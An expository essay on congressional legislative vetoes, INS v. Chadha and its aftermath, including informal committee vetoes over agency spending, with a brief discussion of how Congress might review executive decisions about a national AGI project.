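# Congressional approval and disapproval of executive decisions after INS v. Chadha

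## How Congress delegates decisions and how it can take them back

A legislative veto is a clause in a statute that lets Congress, one of its chambers, or a single committee block an executive branch action without passing a new law. Congress wrote the first one in 1932 and had put them into hundreds of statutes by 1983, when the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that they violate the Constitution. Since then, Congress has tried to keep a say over individual executive decisions through waiting periods, resolutions that go to the president, and conditions on public money.

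Congress needs a way to approve or disapprove executive decisions because it delegates power, which means that it passes statutes giving authority to the president or an agency. It delegates because it has neither the time nor the expertise to settle every lease, licence and deportation itself. But a delegation stays in force until another law changes it. To reverse one use of the power, Congress ordinarily has to pass a new law, which the president who made the decision can veto.

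Suppose a statute lets the president lease surplus naval harbours to private companies whenever a lease would serve the public interest. Some years later, a president leases one harbour for fifty years to a shipping line that most members of Congress distrust. The lease is lawful, but majorities in both chambers want to cancel it.

### Laws and resolutions

The Constitution sets two conditions for making a law. Bicameralism means that the House and the Senate must pass the same text. Presentment means that the bill must then go to the president, who can sign or veto it. A bill also becomes law if the president leaves it unsigned for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. Congress can override a veto with the votes of two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

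Most bills fail well before that point. A committee can decline to send a bill on, a chamber's leaders can decline to schedule it, and in the Senate a minority can hold up a vote by prolonging debate (a filibuster). Suppose a bill to cancel the harbour lease passes the House by 300 votes to 120 and the Senate by 60 to 40, and the president vetoes it. The Senate is seven votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto, so the shipping line keeps its lease.

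Congress can also act by resolution, but of the three types, only a joint resolution has the force of law. A simple resolution passes one chamber alone. If the House passed one declaring the lease void, the lease would continue. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the president, and even a unanimous one would not cancel the lease. A joint resolution passes both chambers, goes to the president and becomes law like a bill. It could cancel the lease, but the president could veto it as he vetoed the bill.

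Congress has long used simple and concurrent resolutions for its internal business. In his history *The Legislative Veto* (1993), Louis Fisher, a separation-of-powers specialist who worked for Congress, cites an 1897 Senate report on the limits of this practice. Under the report's test, a resolution had to go to the president if it was legislative "in its character and effect", whatever its label.

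Nobody disputed that much. The case is harder when the harbour statute itself, signed by the president, lets the House alone cancel a lease by a vote. Attorney General Caleb Cushing touched on this in 1854. Isaac Bowman had claimed half-pay due to his father, the administration had refused him, and the Senate and the House had each passed a resolution referring the claim to the Secretary of the Interior for payment. Cushing advised that the resolutions did not bind the Secretary. But he allowed an exception where "a law, duly enacted" had made an official subject to such a resolution, since the president had consented to the arrangement by approving that law.

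The legislative veto depends on that exception. Fisher thinks the exception makes the constitutional question harder than the Supreme Court acknowledged in 1983, because a president had signed the immigration statute at issue in *Chadha*, including its veto clause. An obvious weakness of this argument is that the president who consents is often not the president whose decision Congress later blocks.

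### The forms of the veto

*Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), from Congress's research office, the Congressional Research Service, describes the main forms of legislative veto. A one-house veto lets either chamber stop an executive action by simple resolution. If the harbour statute had included one, the House's 300 votes would have ended the lease without the agreement of the Senate or the president. A two-house veto requires a concurrent resolution, so the Senate would also have had to agree, and its 60 votes would have been enough. A committee veto requires an agency to get a congressional committee's approval before it acts. The president's officials would have needed approval from, say, the two Armed Services Committees before signing the lease.

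In one of the odder variants, which the Congressional Research Service calls a "one-and-a-half house veto", one chamber can block an action by disapproving it, provided that the other chamber does nothing. Some statutes also required Congress to approve an action before it could go ahead. Although this is not strictly a veto, it gives Congress the same power to stop actions it dislikes.

With any form of legislative veto, Congress needs the president's signature (or an override) only once, to pass the statute that delegates the power. After that, Congress can block particular uses of the power by itself.

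### Hoover's bargain

President Herbert Hoover wanted to merge and rearrange federal agencies to save money, but he expected Congress to ignore his bills or amend them beyond recognition. In his first annual message, in 1929, he suggested that Congress delegate the job to him, subject either to approval by a joint committee or to a power of revision that Congress would have to use within a limited period. By 1932, with the Depression deepening and both parties promising deep cuts in spending, Congress was receptive. Senator David Reed told his colleagues that "if this country ever needed a Mussolini it needs one now". He said that lobbying would defeat the savings if they were left to Congress.

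Hoover signed the resulting act on 30 June 1932. Section 407 required the president to send each reorganisation order to Congress while it was in session, and the order would then wait sixty days. Either chamber could void all or part of the order by passing a resolution of disapproval in that time. Otherwise, the order took effect. The two chambers could also shorten the wait by approving the order in a concurrent resolution.

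Fisher points out that this arrangement greatly favored President Hoover. In ordinary lawmaking, he would have needed both chambers to approve his proposals. Here his orders took effect unless Congress acted to stop them, and committees could not hold them up, nor could senators filibuster or amend them. In exchange, he accepted that either chamber alone could reject them.

Congress adjourned soon after Hoover signed the act, and by the time it returned in December he had lost the election to Franklin Roosevelt. Hoover issued eleven orders consolidating some fifty-eight government activities. On 19 January 1933 the House disapproved all of them because its members preferred to leave the matter to Roosevelt. Ballotpedia's *Legislative veto (administrative state)* counts this as the first legislative veto Congress exercised.

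Five days later Hoover vetoed a bill that would have required a joint committee of Congress to approve large tax refunds. He attached an opinion from his Attorney General, William Mitchell, that raised constitutional doubts about the bill and about the one-house veto in the 1932 act. Mitchell accepted that Congress could delay an executive order, or withdraw the power to make it, so long as it withdrew the power by legislation. He doubted that one chamber could cancel an order by a vote that was not legislation. Congress heeded this objection for a while. On the day before Roosevelt's inauguration, it renewed the reorganisation power for two years without a legislative veto.

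The bargain returned because the House would not delegate without it. In 1937 Roosevelt asked for new reorganisation authority and offered Congress a check by joint resolution, which satisfied both bicameralism and presentment. The Senate agreed. Members of the House saw that they could give power away by a simple majority but would need two-thirds of each chamber to recover it over a veto. When Roosevelt realised in 1938 that his bill would fail, he changed his position within days, and the act of 1939 contained a two-house veto. Congress tightened this to a one-house veto in 1949.

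Fisher concludes that the legislative veto took root through executive initiative, not congressional encroachment. That is clearly right about 1932, but it seems a little generous to Congress for later years, when presidents may have wanted the authority and only put up with the legislative veto as a condition. Roosevelt preferred a check that he could veto, and gave it up only when he had no other way to get the power.

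### The spread to other statutes

Congress soon made the same trade outside reorganisation. Before 1940, a foreigner whom the law required the government to deport could stay only if Congress passed a private bill, a law for that one person. The administration argued that this was a hardship and asked for discretion. Congress let the Attorney General suspend deportations, subject to a two-house veto that it later reduced to one house. This provision eventually led to *Chadha*.

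Congress used the practice more widely during the Second World War. The Lend-Lease Act of 1941, under which the United States supplied its allies, allowed Congress to end the president's emergency authority by concurrent resolution. Roosevelt wrote a private memorandum calling the clause unconstitutional, but he signed the act and did not object publicly, partly because his opponents in Congress had been making the same argument. The memorandum became public only in 1953. The Navy was buying and leasing land faster than Congress could authorise each purchase, so from 1942 it submitted its proposals informally to the Naval Affairs Committees. In 1944 Congress put the arrangement into law, requiring the Secretary of the Navy to "come into agreement" with the committees.

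Presidents objected to committee vetoes more than to the other forms. Their bargaining position was weak, because Congress could always threaten to delegate nothing, and an administration with bases to build was better off accepting a committee veto. In January 1951 Congress barred the military departments from transferring any land or buildings without a new statute. Harry Truman complained about the delays this would cause. Congress then passed a bill to replace the ban with a requirement that the departments reach agreement with the Armed Services Committees on certain transactions. Truman vetoed that bill, but later that year he signed another with much the same requirement.

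In the 1970s Congress put legislative vetoes in statutes on war powers, national emergencies, the withholding of appropriated funds, federal salaries and agency regulations. President Jimmy Carter announced in 1978 that he would treat them all as requirements to notify Congress and wait, but he did not accept that the votes could bind him. By the time of *Chadha*, nearly 200 statutory provisions besides the one in that case contained a veto, according to Justice Byron White. The Congressional Research Service's figure of hundreds of statutes is also approximate, but similar in scale.

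### Discrete executive decisions

Some of these vetoes applied to general policy, such as a regulation covering a whole industry. Others applied to a discrete executive decision, meaning a single act such as one deportation, one land transfer or one arms sale. On the day Carter issued his statement, reporters asked whether he would obey a congressional vote against a pending package of arms for the Middle East. His Attorney General, Griffin Bell, replied that the vote would not bind the president, but that he might respect it out of "comity" between the branches.

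The difference matters because the harder an act is to undo, the more depends on whether Congress can stop it beforehand rather than legislate afterwards. A regulation operates for years, so a law that overturns it after eighteen months still prevents most of its effects. A law forbidding an arms sale achieves little once the weapons have arrived, and the government that received them may not intend to return them. The harbour lease falls somewhere between the two, since a later Congress could cancel it and pay compensation.

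Congress also cannot easily solve the problem by drafting the original statute more tightly. It can forbid harbour leases to companies from named countries, but it cannot list in advance every lease it would regret. However, a discrete decision is convenient to review. It is a single act, usually with a date and a document, so the executive has a clear moment at which to notify Congress and wait.

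Decisions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, could be of this kind if the government came to make them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which the commission defined more ambitiously as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. It proposed broad multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch and a top-priority rating for AI supplies under the defence procurement rules. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios in February 2025 that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the method to the executive. Under that plan, officials using delegated power would decide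 when to begin a training run (the computation that produces or further develops a model) and when to put the resulting model to use. Existing federal efforts are more modest. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, joins 15 agencies with industry, universities and the national laboratories to apply AI to science, according to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. Agencies had committed over $5 billion to it by July 2026, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). In October 2026 Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate federal work on AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because an executive order described in the White House's *Fact Sheet*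 (2026) had replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" a few days earlier. Neither effort is a national AGI project, meaning a government-run or government-directed programme to build AGI. If Congress creates one, it can write the terms of its own review into the same statute, as it did for Hoover.

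## What INS v. Chadha decided and why

The U.S. Supreme Court case *INS v. Chadha* (1983) began with an overstayed student visa. Jagdish Rai Chadha, a man of Indian descent from Kenya, entered the United States in 1966 on a British passport. When his visa expired on 30 June 1972, he had no obvious country to go to. According to Joseph Postell's *Chevron and Chadha* (2026), he did not qualify for citizenship in newly independent Kenya, which required a Kenyan-born parent as well as birth in Kenya, and Britain's Immigration Act of 1971 excluded him too.

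The Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) began deportation proceedings against Chadha in October 1973. He conceded that the law required him to leave and asked the government to suspend his deportation. To qualify, he needed seven years of continuous residence, good moral character, and proof that deportation would cause "extreme hardship". On 25 June 1974 an immigration judge, acting for the Attorney General, found that he met all three conditions and granted the suspension.

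The statute required the Attorney General to report every suspension to Congress, with reasons. Either chamber could then pass a simple resolution against it until the end of the following session. If one did, the Attorney General had to deport the person. Otherwise, he had to cancel the proceedings, and the person became a permanent resident.

Congress did nothing about Chadha for about a year and a half. Its time to act would run out on 19 December 1975. On 12 December, Representative Joshua Eilberg, chair of the House immigration subcommittee, introduced a resolution against permanent residence for Chadha and five other people. The House passed it four days later without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no copies of the text. Eilberg told them that his committee had reviewed 340 cases and felt that these six did not meet the statutory requirements, particularly on hardship. Eilberg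 himself may not have understood the procedure. A year earlier, a colleague had asked him whether a similar resolution merely confirmed what the Attorney General intended to do, and he had more or less agreed, although it overruled the Attorney General.

Chadha argued that the veto clause was unconstitutional. The immigration judge and the Board of Immigration Appeals both said they had no power to decide that, and the judge ordered him deported. When he went to the federal appeals court, the INS took his side, so the two chambers of Congress defended the clause themselves. Chadha won there in 1980. The Supreme Court heard argument twice and ruled for him on 23 June 1983 by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices, Lewis Powell agreed with the result but not the reasoning, and Byron White and William Rehnquist dissented. Rehnquist dissented on severability because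 he thought Congress would not have let the Attorney General suspend deportations without keeping a veto.

### Burger's argument

Burger was willing to concede that the legislative veto was useful. Nor did its popularity count in its favour. He quoted a tally of 295 veto procedures that Congress had put into 196 statutes since 1932, more than half of them after 1969, and treated the growth as a reason to look harder. His argument had four premises:

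1. When Congress legislates, both chambers must pass the measure, and the president must have the chance to sign or veto it.
2. An action by Congress is legislative if it alters the legal rights, duties and relations of people outside the legislative branch.
3. The House's vote altered the rights and duties of Chadha and of the Attorney General.
4. Where the Constitution lets one chamber act alone with binding force, it does so in explicit terms, and no such provision covers this vote.

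If all four hold, the House legislated without the Senate or the president, and its vote was void. By the same reasoning, a House vote to cancel the harbour lease in the earlier example would also be void, because it would take away the shipping line's right to the harbour.

No one on the Court disputed that a law needs bicameralism (passage by both chambers) and presentment to the president. The justices disagreed about whether a veto under an existing statute counts as making a law. Burger relied on a clause that requires presentment of every "Order, Resolution, or Vote" for which both chambers' agreement is necessary. The drafters of the Constitution added it after James Madison warned that Congress could avoid the president by calling a bill a "resolution". White read the same history more narrowly. Pennsylvania's legislature had used "resolves" to escape its own rules for passing bills,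 and in his view the drafters wanted to stop Congress from making new law that way. He argued that a legislative veto makes no new law because it can only block what an official has proposed, and that Congress created it by a statute that had itself met both requirements.

White also cited a precedent from 1789. The First Congress, which included many of the Constitution's framers, re-enacted an ordinance under which the governor and judges of the Northwest Territory could adopt laws that stood unless Congress disapproved them. In 1795 the House voted to disapprove all but one of the laws from a session three years earlier. The Senate refused to agree, and White found no sign that anyone had planned to send the resolution to the president. He admitted that this evidence was not conclusive. The episode also supports a two-house veto better than the one-house veto used against Chadha, because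 the House could not disapprove the laws without the Senate.

Burger replied briefly that a law cannot amend the Constitution, so neither Congress's proper passage of the veto clause nor a president's signature could make it valid. This rejected the exception that Attorney General Cushing had allowed in 1854. Presidential consent was not straightforward in this case anyway. Roosevelt had signed the original two-house version in 1940, but Harry Truman, for unrelated reasons, vetoed the 1952 act containing the one-house version, and Congress overrode him.

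An essay on Just Security, a law and policy site, criticises Burger for disregarding decades in which presidents signed nearly all statutes with legislative vetoes without objection. That is a little unfair, because he mentioned in a footnote that eleven presidents, from Wilson to Reagan, had at some point challenged them. But the executive's record was less consistent than the footnote suggests. White pointed out that the Justice Department had defended the veto over reorganisation plans in 1949 and Attorney General Bell had done so again in 1977.

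Burger's definition of legislative action as action that alters people's legal rights and duties has attracted the most criticism, because federal agencies do this all the time. A safety regulation can bind every factory in the country without a vote in either chamber. Under this definition, the Attorney General was also legislating when he let Chadha stay in the country.

Congress's lawyers made this argument to the Court. Burger answered in a footnote that the Attorney General was executing a statute and could not go beyond its limits. The courts could stop him if he tried, Burger wrote, whereas nothing comparable restrained a one-house veto. White replied that the courts provided no such restraint in this case. Elsewhere in the opinion, Burger acknowledged that he knew of no federal court that had ever reviewed a decision to suspend a deportation. The person who benefits from a suspension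 has no reason to appeal it, and nobody else has the right to.

White also pointed out that the Court had earlier upheld a statute under which restrictions on marketing farm produce took effect only if enough of the affected farmers voted for them. Burger's reasoning therefore seemed to allow Congress to give private citizens a veto over deportations but not to keep one for itself.

White seems to have the better of this exchange. Even *The Legislative Veto in Times of Political Reversal* (Herz 1997), which defends the result in *Chadha*, accepts that the argument has a "fatal flaw" when put this way. Part of Burger's opinion uses a stronger version. Without the veto clause, Congress could have forced the Attorney General to deport Chadha only by passing a law, if it could have done so at all. The House's vote therefore did what would otherwise have required a law. This comparison does not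 depend on any theory of what the Attorney General was doing, but it assumes that Congress had given him an unconditional power to suspend deportations, when the statute had made each suspension subject to a vote.

Burger and White disagreed about what the House's vote changed. In Burger's view, Chadha would have stayed in the country if the House had not acted. In White's view, a suspension only deferred deportation, so Chadha remained deportable until Congress let the time for a veto run out. Changing his status from deportable to resident required the agreement of the Attorney General, the House and the Senate, and any one of them could prevent it. That was also true under the old system of private bills, except that Congress could override a president's veto.

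White's account oddly implies that a one-house veto is constitutionally safer than a two-house veto, because under a two-house veto a change can go through even though one chamber has voted against it. White accepted this implication. Burger objected that Congress cannot enact the executive's proposals by staying silent, and White answered that the Court itself often treated congressional silence as approval of an agency's actions.

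White's baseline suits statutes under which the executive proposes something and waits, such as a reorganisation plan or an arms sale. It does not fit a clause that lets Congress end something already under way, such as the War Powers Resolution of 1973's provision for withdrawing troops from hostilities by concurrent resolution, because that vote plainly changes the existing position. Burger did not distinguish between the two types, and his rule covers both.

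The Constitution explicitly lets the House alone impeach officials, and the Senate alone try impeachments, confirm appointments and consent to treaties. Burger inferred that the drafters knew how to give one chamber binding power when they wanted to. White replied that none of these powers is exercised under a statute and most are not legislative, so the list shows little about what Congress may reserve when it delegates. His criticism is fair but has limited force. If the House's vote was legislation, Burger needed the list only to show that no exception applied, and White did not claim that one did.

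White's larger, practical complaint was that the ruling left Congress a choice between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its power to officials. Burger said that Congress still had plenty of tools, including expiry dates on delegated powers, reporting requirements, and waiting periods before a decision takes effect. White thought these inferior because Congress would still have to pass a law to stop a decision. He also quoted a warning that correcting a decision afterwards can itself do harm, for example by straining relations with a country whose arms purchase Congress has rescinded.

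### Powell's narrower ground

Powell would have struck down the House's vote without ruling on legislative vetoes in general. In his view, the House had acted like a court because it decided that six named people failed a statutory test, rather than laying down a rule. A court or agency would have had to follow settled rules and give Chadha a hearing and the right to a lawyer, but the House did none of this. Powell compared the vote to one chamber finding someone guilty after a jury had acquitted them.

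Burger was not persuaded, because no court could have heard a challenge to the suspension. Powell replied that this missed the point because the danger lay in a legislature judging an individual, whether or not a court would otherwise have done so.

Under Powell's reasoning, the two-house veto that Congress then held over major arms sales would have survived *Chadha*. When Congress votes against sending missiles to a foreign government, it makes a judgement about foreign policy and does not find that any person has failed a legal test. A vote against putting a government-owned machine, such as an AI model, into service would be much the same, because the machine has no rights for Congress to adjudicate. But if a private company held a licence to operate the machine, and the House revoked it because it believed the company had broken the safety conditions, that would be close to what happened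 to Chadha. Drafting would therefore have mattered under Powell's approach, because a veto would have been more likely to survive if Congress voted on whether a decision was wise than if it voted on whether somebody had complied with the law.

Powell said that the validity of these vetoes might depend on the context, and that he would hesitate to condemn them all based on one unusual case. He did not say that any of them was valid. The appeals court had similarly noted that its view might differ where Congress could not set criteria in advance because the future was too unpredictable or the subject too complex. Decisions about a new technology fit that description fairly well. However, five other justices joined Burger's opinion, and his reasoning makes no exceptions for subject matter.

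### How far the rule reaches

The Court soon made clear that two-house vetoes were also unconstitutional. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Congressional Research Service recounts, the Court affirmed without an opinion a lower court's judgment in *Consumers Union v. FTC*. The case concerned a 1980 law that let the two chambers together block a Federal Trade Commission rule by concurrent resolution. Such a resolution satisfied bicameralism but not presentment. The commission was also an independent agency, which Congress had designed to be partly insulated from the president. White thought Burger's argument was especially weak when applied to such an agency, and he dissented again.

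*Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) extended the principle to officials whom Congress can remove. A deficit-reduction law had given one such official, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, the final say over which spending cuts the president must make. The Court held that an officer under Congress's control could not execute the law, because this would in effect give Congress a veto. The majority said that once Congress has passed a statute, it can control how the executive carries out that statute only by passing another.

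The Congressional Research Service suggests that *Bowsher* is best read as a separate rule. In *Chadha*, the Court objected that Congress had made law without following the procedure for making law. In *Bowsher*, it objected that Congress had taken part in carrying out the law, which no procedure short of new legislation could have fixed. Attorney General Mitchell had raised this second objection in 1933, and Antonin Scalia, then a Justice Department lawyer and later a Supreme Court justice, made it to a House subcommittee in 1976. According to Postell, Scalia argued that once Congress delegates authority to another branch, only that branch may exercise it. Under the two rulings, even if Congress's lawyers persuade a court that a veto is not legislation, they still have to explain why it is not execution.

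In 1986 Congress transferred Washington's two airports from the federal government to a new regional authority and set up a review board that could overrule the authority's directors. The board consisted of nine members of Congress, eight of them from the committees on transportation and appropriations. The statute said that they served "in their individual capacities", as representatives of the airports' users. The board never objected to the directors' plan for expanding National Airport, but a residents' group that opposed the extra noise sued. In 1991 the Court held the arrangement unconstitutional because it let members of Congress escape the constitutional limits on their power by serving under another title. When Congress replaced the board's veto with a power to recommend and delay, an appeals court struck that down as well.

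*Chadha* does not bind the states, whose constitutions have their own rules for making laws, but state judges still find it persuasive. In the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein* (2025), the governor challenged a ten-member legislative committee's power to halt agency rules. Under the committee's quorum rules, as few as four legislators, about three per cent of the legislature, could stop a rule. The committee had held up a ban on conversion therapy by licensed counsellors for about three years in total and blocked an update to the commercial building code indefinitely.

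Four of the seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court adopted Burger's test. They held that all five of the committee's powers violated the state's own requirements of bicameralism and presentment, including the power to suspend rules, which the court had upheld in 1992 because suspensions were temporary. They also struck down an automatic pause of 30 days or more while the committee reviewed a rule. This seems stricter than *Chadha*, since Burger had approved of statutes that make the executive report and wait, although in Wisconsin the length of the pause depended partly on what the committee did. The court did not resolve the old difficulty that if a committee legislates when it blocks a rule, an agency presumably legislates when it makes one. Neither side had asked it to.

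### Whether Chadha was right

Scholars disagree about Burger's reasoning and about how much the decision harmed Congress. "The Chadha Presidency", a forthcoming *Georgetown Law Journal* article by Georgetown law professor Josh Chafetz, presents the most pessimistic view of that harm. According to Postell, a central theme of the article is that *Chadha* helped produce a "supine legislature".

Emergency powers are probably the best evidence for this view. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wide control over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The original act let Congress end those powers by concurrent resolution, without the president's agreement (Legal Planet, *Bring Back the Legislative Veto*, 2026). Now Congress must pass a law, which the president can veto. In the litigation over President Trump's tariffs, Justice Neil Gorsuch observed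 that "retrieving a lost power is no easy business in our constitutional order". Weitzman (2021) argues that the Court could have preserved the legislative veto over national emergencies by asking whether the arrangement upset the balance between the branches, instead of which category the vote belonged in. On this account, the president has only the emergency powers that Congress grants him.

*Reassessing the Legislative Veto* (Bradley 2021) disputes the claim that *Chadha* is a chief reason why presidents can use delegated power so freely. Congress has found workarounds that soften the loss, and some studies, including Bradley's, conclude that it seldom used its vetoes when it had them. The figures are mixed. Congress blocked none of the eleven measures that presidents submitted under a 1975 energy law. But White counted 23 rejections among 115 reorganisation plans, a non-trivial rate of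 one in five, and 65 among the hundreds of proposals to delay spending. A count of vetoes also misses any proposal that an administration softened or dropped because it expected to lose. Agencies can ignore informal workarounds, and binding ones generally have to survive the president's veto, the obstacle that the legislative veto removed.

Herz gives a different defense of the decision, arguing that a later Congress could use a veto to change policies it lacked the votes to repeal. In February 1995 the new Republican House voted 286 to 141 to impose cost-benefit tests on major regulations, even where existing statutes put health first. The bill stalled in the Senate. With a one-house veto, the House could have achieved much of the same result by itself by rejecting regulations one after another.

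This is a serious objection to a veto over regulations, because many statutes order an agency to regulate, and a chamber that rejects every rule defeats the order. The objection is weaker for many individual executive decisions. A statute that permits arms sales or harbour leases does not require any particular one, so blocking a single sale leaves the earlier Congress's policy largely intact, though blocking every sale would not.

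The most direct case for overruling *Chadha* comes from Postell, who teaches politics at Hillsdale College. He accuses the Court of "selective formalism," applying strict categories to Congress and loose ones to agencies. His argument is based on the nondelegation doctrine, the principle that Congress may not give away its legislative power. By White's count in 1983, the Court had struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. In other cases it has said that an official who uses broad discretion under a statute is executing the law, not making it. Postell replies that, if so, a chamber that reverses the official's choice is not making law either, and does not need to involve the other chamber or the president. If the official is making law, he argues, the delegation itself is unconstitutional. In his view, the Court must either enforce the nondelegation doctrine or allow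 the legislative veto to be consistent.

This is a good argument against Burger's definition, but it is less clear that it would restore the veto. Postell says that a veto is not legislation because Congress is only specifying what its own statute means. In *Bowsher*, however, the Court treated interpreting a statute in order to apply it as part of executing the law, which Congress may not do. Postell's position therefore seems to require the Court to abandon much of *Bowsher* as well.

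The Court has shown little interest in either step. In 2025 it rejected another nondelegation challenge, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, so Postell's condition for overruling *Chadha* is currently met. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh, concurring, repeated the argument from Burger's footnote that an official carrying out a statute is not legislating.

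## Congressional votes that have effects without legal force

Since *Chadha*, neither a committee nor a single chamber can legally bind an official by a vote, but officials often comply anyway. When an official defies a legally binding vote, someone with a stake in the matter can ask a court to enforce it. When the vote isn't binding, Congress has to respond itself, usually by cutting the official's money or discretion the next time it legislates. If the House resolved that the Navy should cancel the harbour lease from the earlier example, the Navy might comply because it needs the same members to vote for its shipbuilding budget.

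### Committee vetoes over spending

Committee vetoes mostly concern how agencies move money. Congress appropriates money by account, and its committees expect agencies to follow a more detailed breakdown within each account. "Reprogramming" is a shift of money within one account. A transfer between accounts requires statutory authority.

Suppose the Navy has $40 million for dredging that it no longer needs, and it wants to spend the money on pier repairs in the same account. A clause in the appropriations act, or an understanding with Congress, requires certain committees to approve the change first. But the president called the clause void in a signing statement (a written comment on a new law) when he signed the act. President George H. W. Bush did this in October 1991, writing that he would treat the committee vetoes in one appropriations act as having "no legal force or effect". If the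 president is right, the Navy only has to tell the committees what it is doing.

The Navy asks congressional committees for approval even though that approval has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) describes the procedure in a Defense Department regulation from 2000. The department uses one form to record the baseline for the year's spending and another to request approval for a change. Depending on the request, it may need letters from the Appropriations, Armed Services or Intelligence Committees. It then changes the spending by the lowest amount any of them has approved. If three committees agreed to $40 million for piers and a fourth agreed to $25 million, the Navy would move $25 million. The Navy could appeal to the fourth committee but would not overrule it, so in practice each committee has a veto.

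Fisher's explanation is that a president and his lawyers can risk a confrontation over constitutional principle, while an agency has to go back every year to the committees that authorise its programmes and provide its funds. The agency therefore has much more reason to reach a compromise and keep to it.

The courts have allowed agencies to defer in this way. A federal statute required the General Services Administration, which manages government property, to notify committees before negotiated sales worth more than $10,000. Under the agency's own rules, a sale could go ahead after 35 days if the committees made no adverse comment. In 1983 the Claims Court held that this amounted to a committee veto and was unconstitutional under *Chadha*. An appeals court reversed the next year. It found "nothing unconstitutional" about an agency choosing to respect a committee's objections, because the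 agency was legally free to sell the property anyway.

Congress also found a kind of committee veto that presidents accepted. In 1955 President Eisenhower signed an appropriations bill that let either Appropriations Committee stop the Defense Department from contracting out certain work, but announced that the executive branch would regard the clause as invalid. Congress then drafted legislation that barred appropriations for some real estate transactions until the Public Works Committees approved the contracts. Because this restrained other congressional committees, not the executive, Eisenhower's Attorney General advised him that it was constitutional.

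Fisher counted more than 200 new legislative vetoes enacted between *Chadha* and October 1992, most of them committee vetoes. The Congressional Research Service put the total at more than 400 by 2005. These figures probably overstate the number of separate powers, because Congress repeats many of the same clauses in each year's appropriations acts. One act for the 2002 fiscal year contained 20 committee vetoes. Some vetoes are also trivial. The act that Bush objected to in 1991 required senior officials to get approval before spending more than $5,000 to redecorate their offices.

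There is less evidence on whether agencies still comply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025), by an advocate of emergency powers reform, reports that committee vetoes "still work". This is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Compliance is hard to measure because much of it consists of letters between agencies and committees, and because an agency that expects a refusal may never ask for approval.

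### NASA and the Appropriations Committees

Fisher's main example of an informal veto comes from NASA. In the early 1980s Congress capped spending on various NASA programmes, usually at the level the president had requested. NASA could exceed a cap if the Appropriations Committees agreed. In July 1984 President Reagan signed an appropriations bill containing seven committee vetoes and said he would implement the bill consistently with *Chadha*, implying that agencies could notify the committees and then do as they liked.

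The House Appropriations Committee replied that it would repeal both its veto and NASA's authority to exceed the ceilings. NASA would then need a new law each time a programme exceeded its ceiling, as *Chadha* strictly required.

This would have been much worse for NASA than asking two committees. On 9 August its administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees to propose a compromise. Congress would take the ceilings and the veto out of the law and list the ceilings in the conference report, which explains a bill but has no legal force. In return, NASA would not exceed the ceilings without the committees' approval.

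The committees kept their control, and Reagan no longer had a clause to object to. NASA was still keeping the agreement when Fisher wrote in 1993. The letter did not legally bind NASA, but if the agency broke its promise, the committees could put the ceilings back into the statute without any exception.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* (2005), the Navy's wartime arrangement with the Naval Affairs Committees also rested on a letter, which Navy Secretary Frank Knox sent in 1943, until Congress wrote the arrangement into law. Beggs did the reverse and moved a statutory requirement into a letter, because *Chadha* applied only to vetoes in statutes.

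Congress sometimes carried out its threat to withdraw authority, as it did in a dispute over foreign aid. In 1987 the White House budget director, James Miller, objected to a clause that required the administration to get written approval from the Appropriations Committees before transferring aid money between accounts. The House committee offered to repeal both the clause and the authority to make transfers. Its subcommittee chairman, David Obey, said, "the hell with it, spend the money like we appropriated it". Miller's office backed down, but he objected again the next year, and Congress deleted both the clause and the transfer authority. In 1989 the two sides agreed on a clause that required the administration only to follow the committees' "regular notification procedures", which gave the committees fifteen days to object. The administration could legally ignore an objection, but it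 would probably lose its transfer authority the following year.

Informal vetoes can apply to foreign policy as well as routine budget matters. In 1989, Secretary of State James Baker sought $50 million in humanitarian aid for the Contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. In return, he promised that the Contras would receive nothing after 30 November unless party leaders and the relevant committees sent him letters of approval. Four members of Congress sued, arguing that this was a forbidden legislative veto. A federal court dismissed the case because the members lacked standing (the right to bring the claim) and because the case raised a question of defence and foreign policy that was for the elected branches to decide.

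Robert Bork, a former federal judge, thought Baker's promise "even more objectionable" than the veto in *Chadha* because it gave control to committees rather than a whole chamber. As a criticism of who decides, this seems right, since every member of the chamber could at least vote on a one-house veto. Fisher blames the Court for the resulting system, which he calls "more convoluted, cumbersome, and covert" than the one before 1983.

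### The Iran resolution of June 2026

The war with Iran was a much larger test of whether a president would obey a vote of both chambers. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026, and Congress had not authorised it. Section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to remove American forces from unauthorised hostilities abroad if Congress "so directs by concurrent resolution". The House passed such a resolution on 3 June by 215 votes to 208, and the Senate followed on 23 June by 50 to 48. The resolution exempted forces needed to defend the United States or its partners from imminent attack. It was the first concurrent resolution under the 1973 law to pass both chambers. The House had passed similar resolutions in 1993, 2014 and 2020, but none got out of committee in the Senate.

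Representative Gregory Meeks, who sponsored the resolution to halt the Iran war, said that it was binding and that the president "must cease all hostilities against Iran" (Defense One, 2026, *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran*). But a White House official told Reuters that the resolution had no force of law because it did not go to the president, and that it had passed only because two Republicans were absent (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump*). The official added that a ceasefire on 7 April had already ended the hostilities, in which case even a binding resolution would have had nothing to end.

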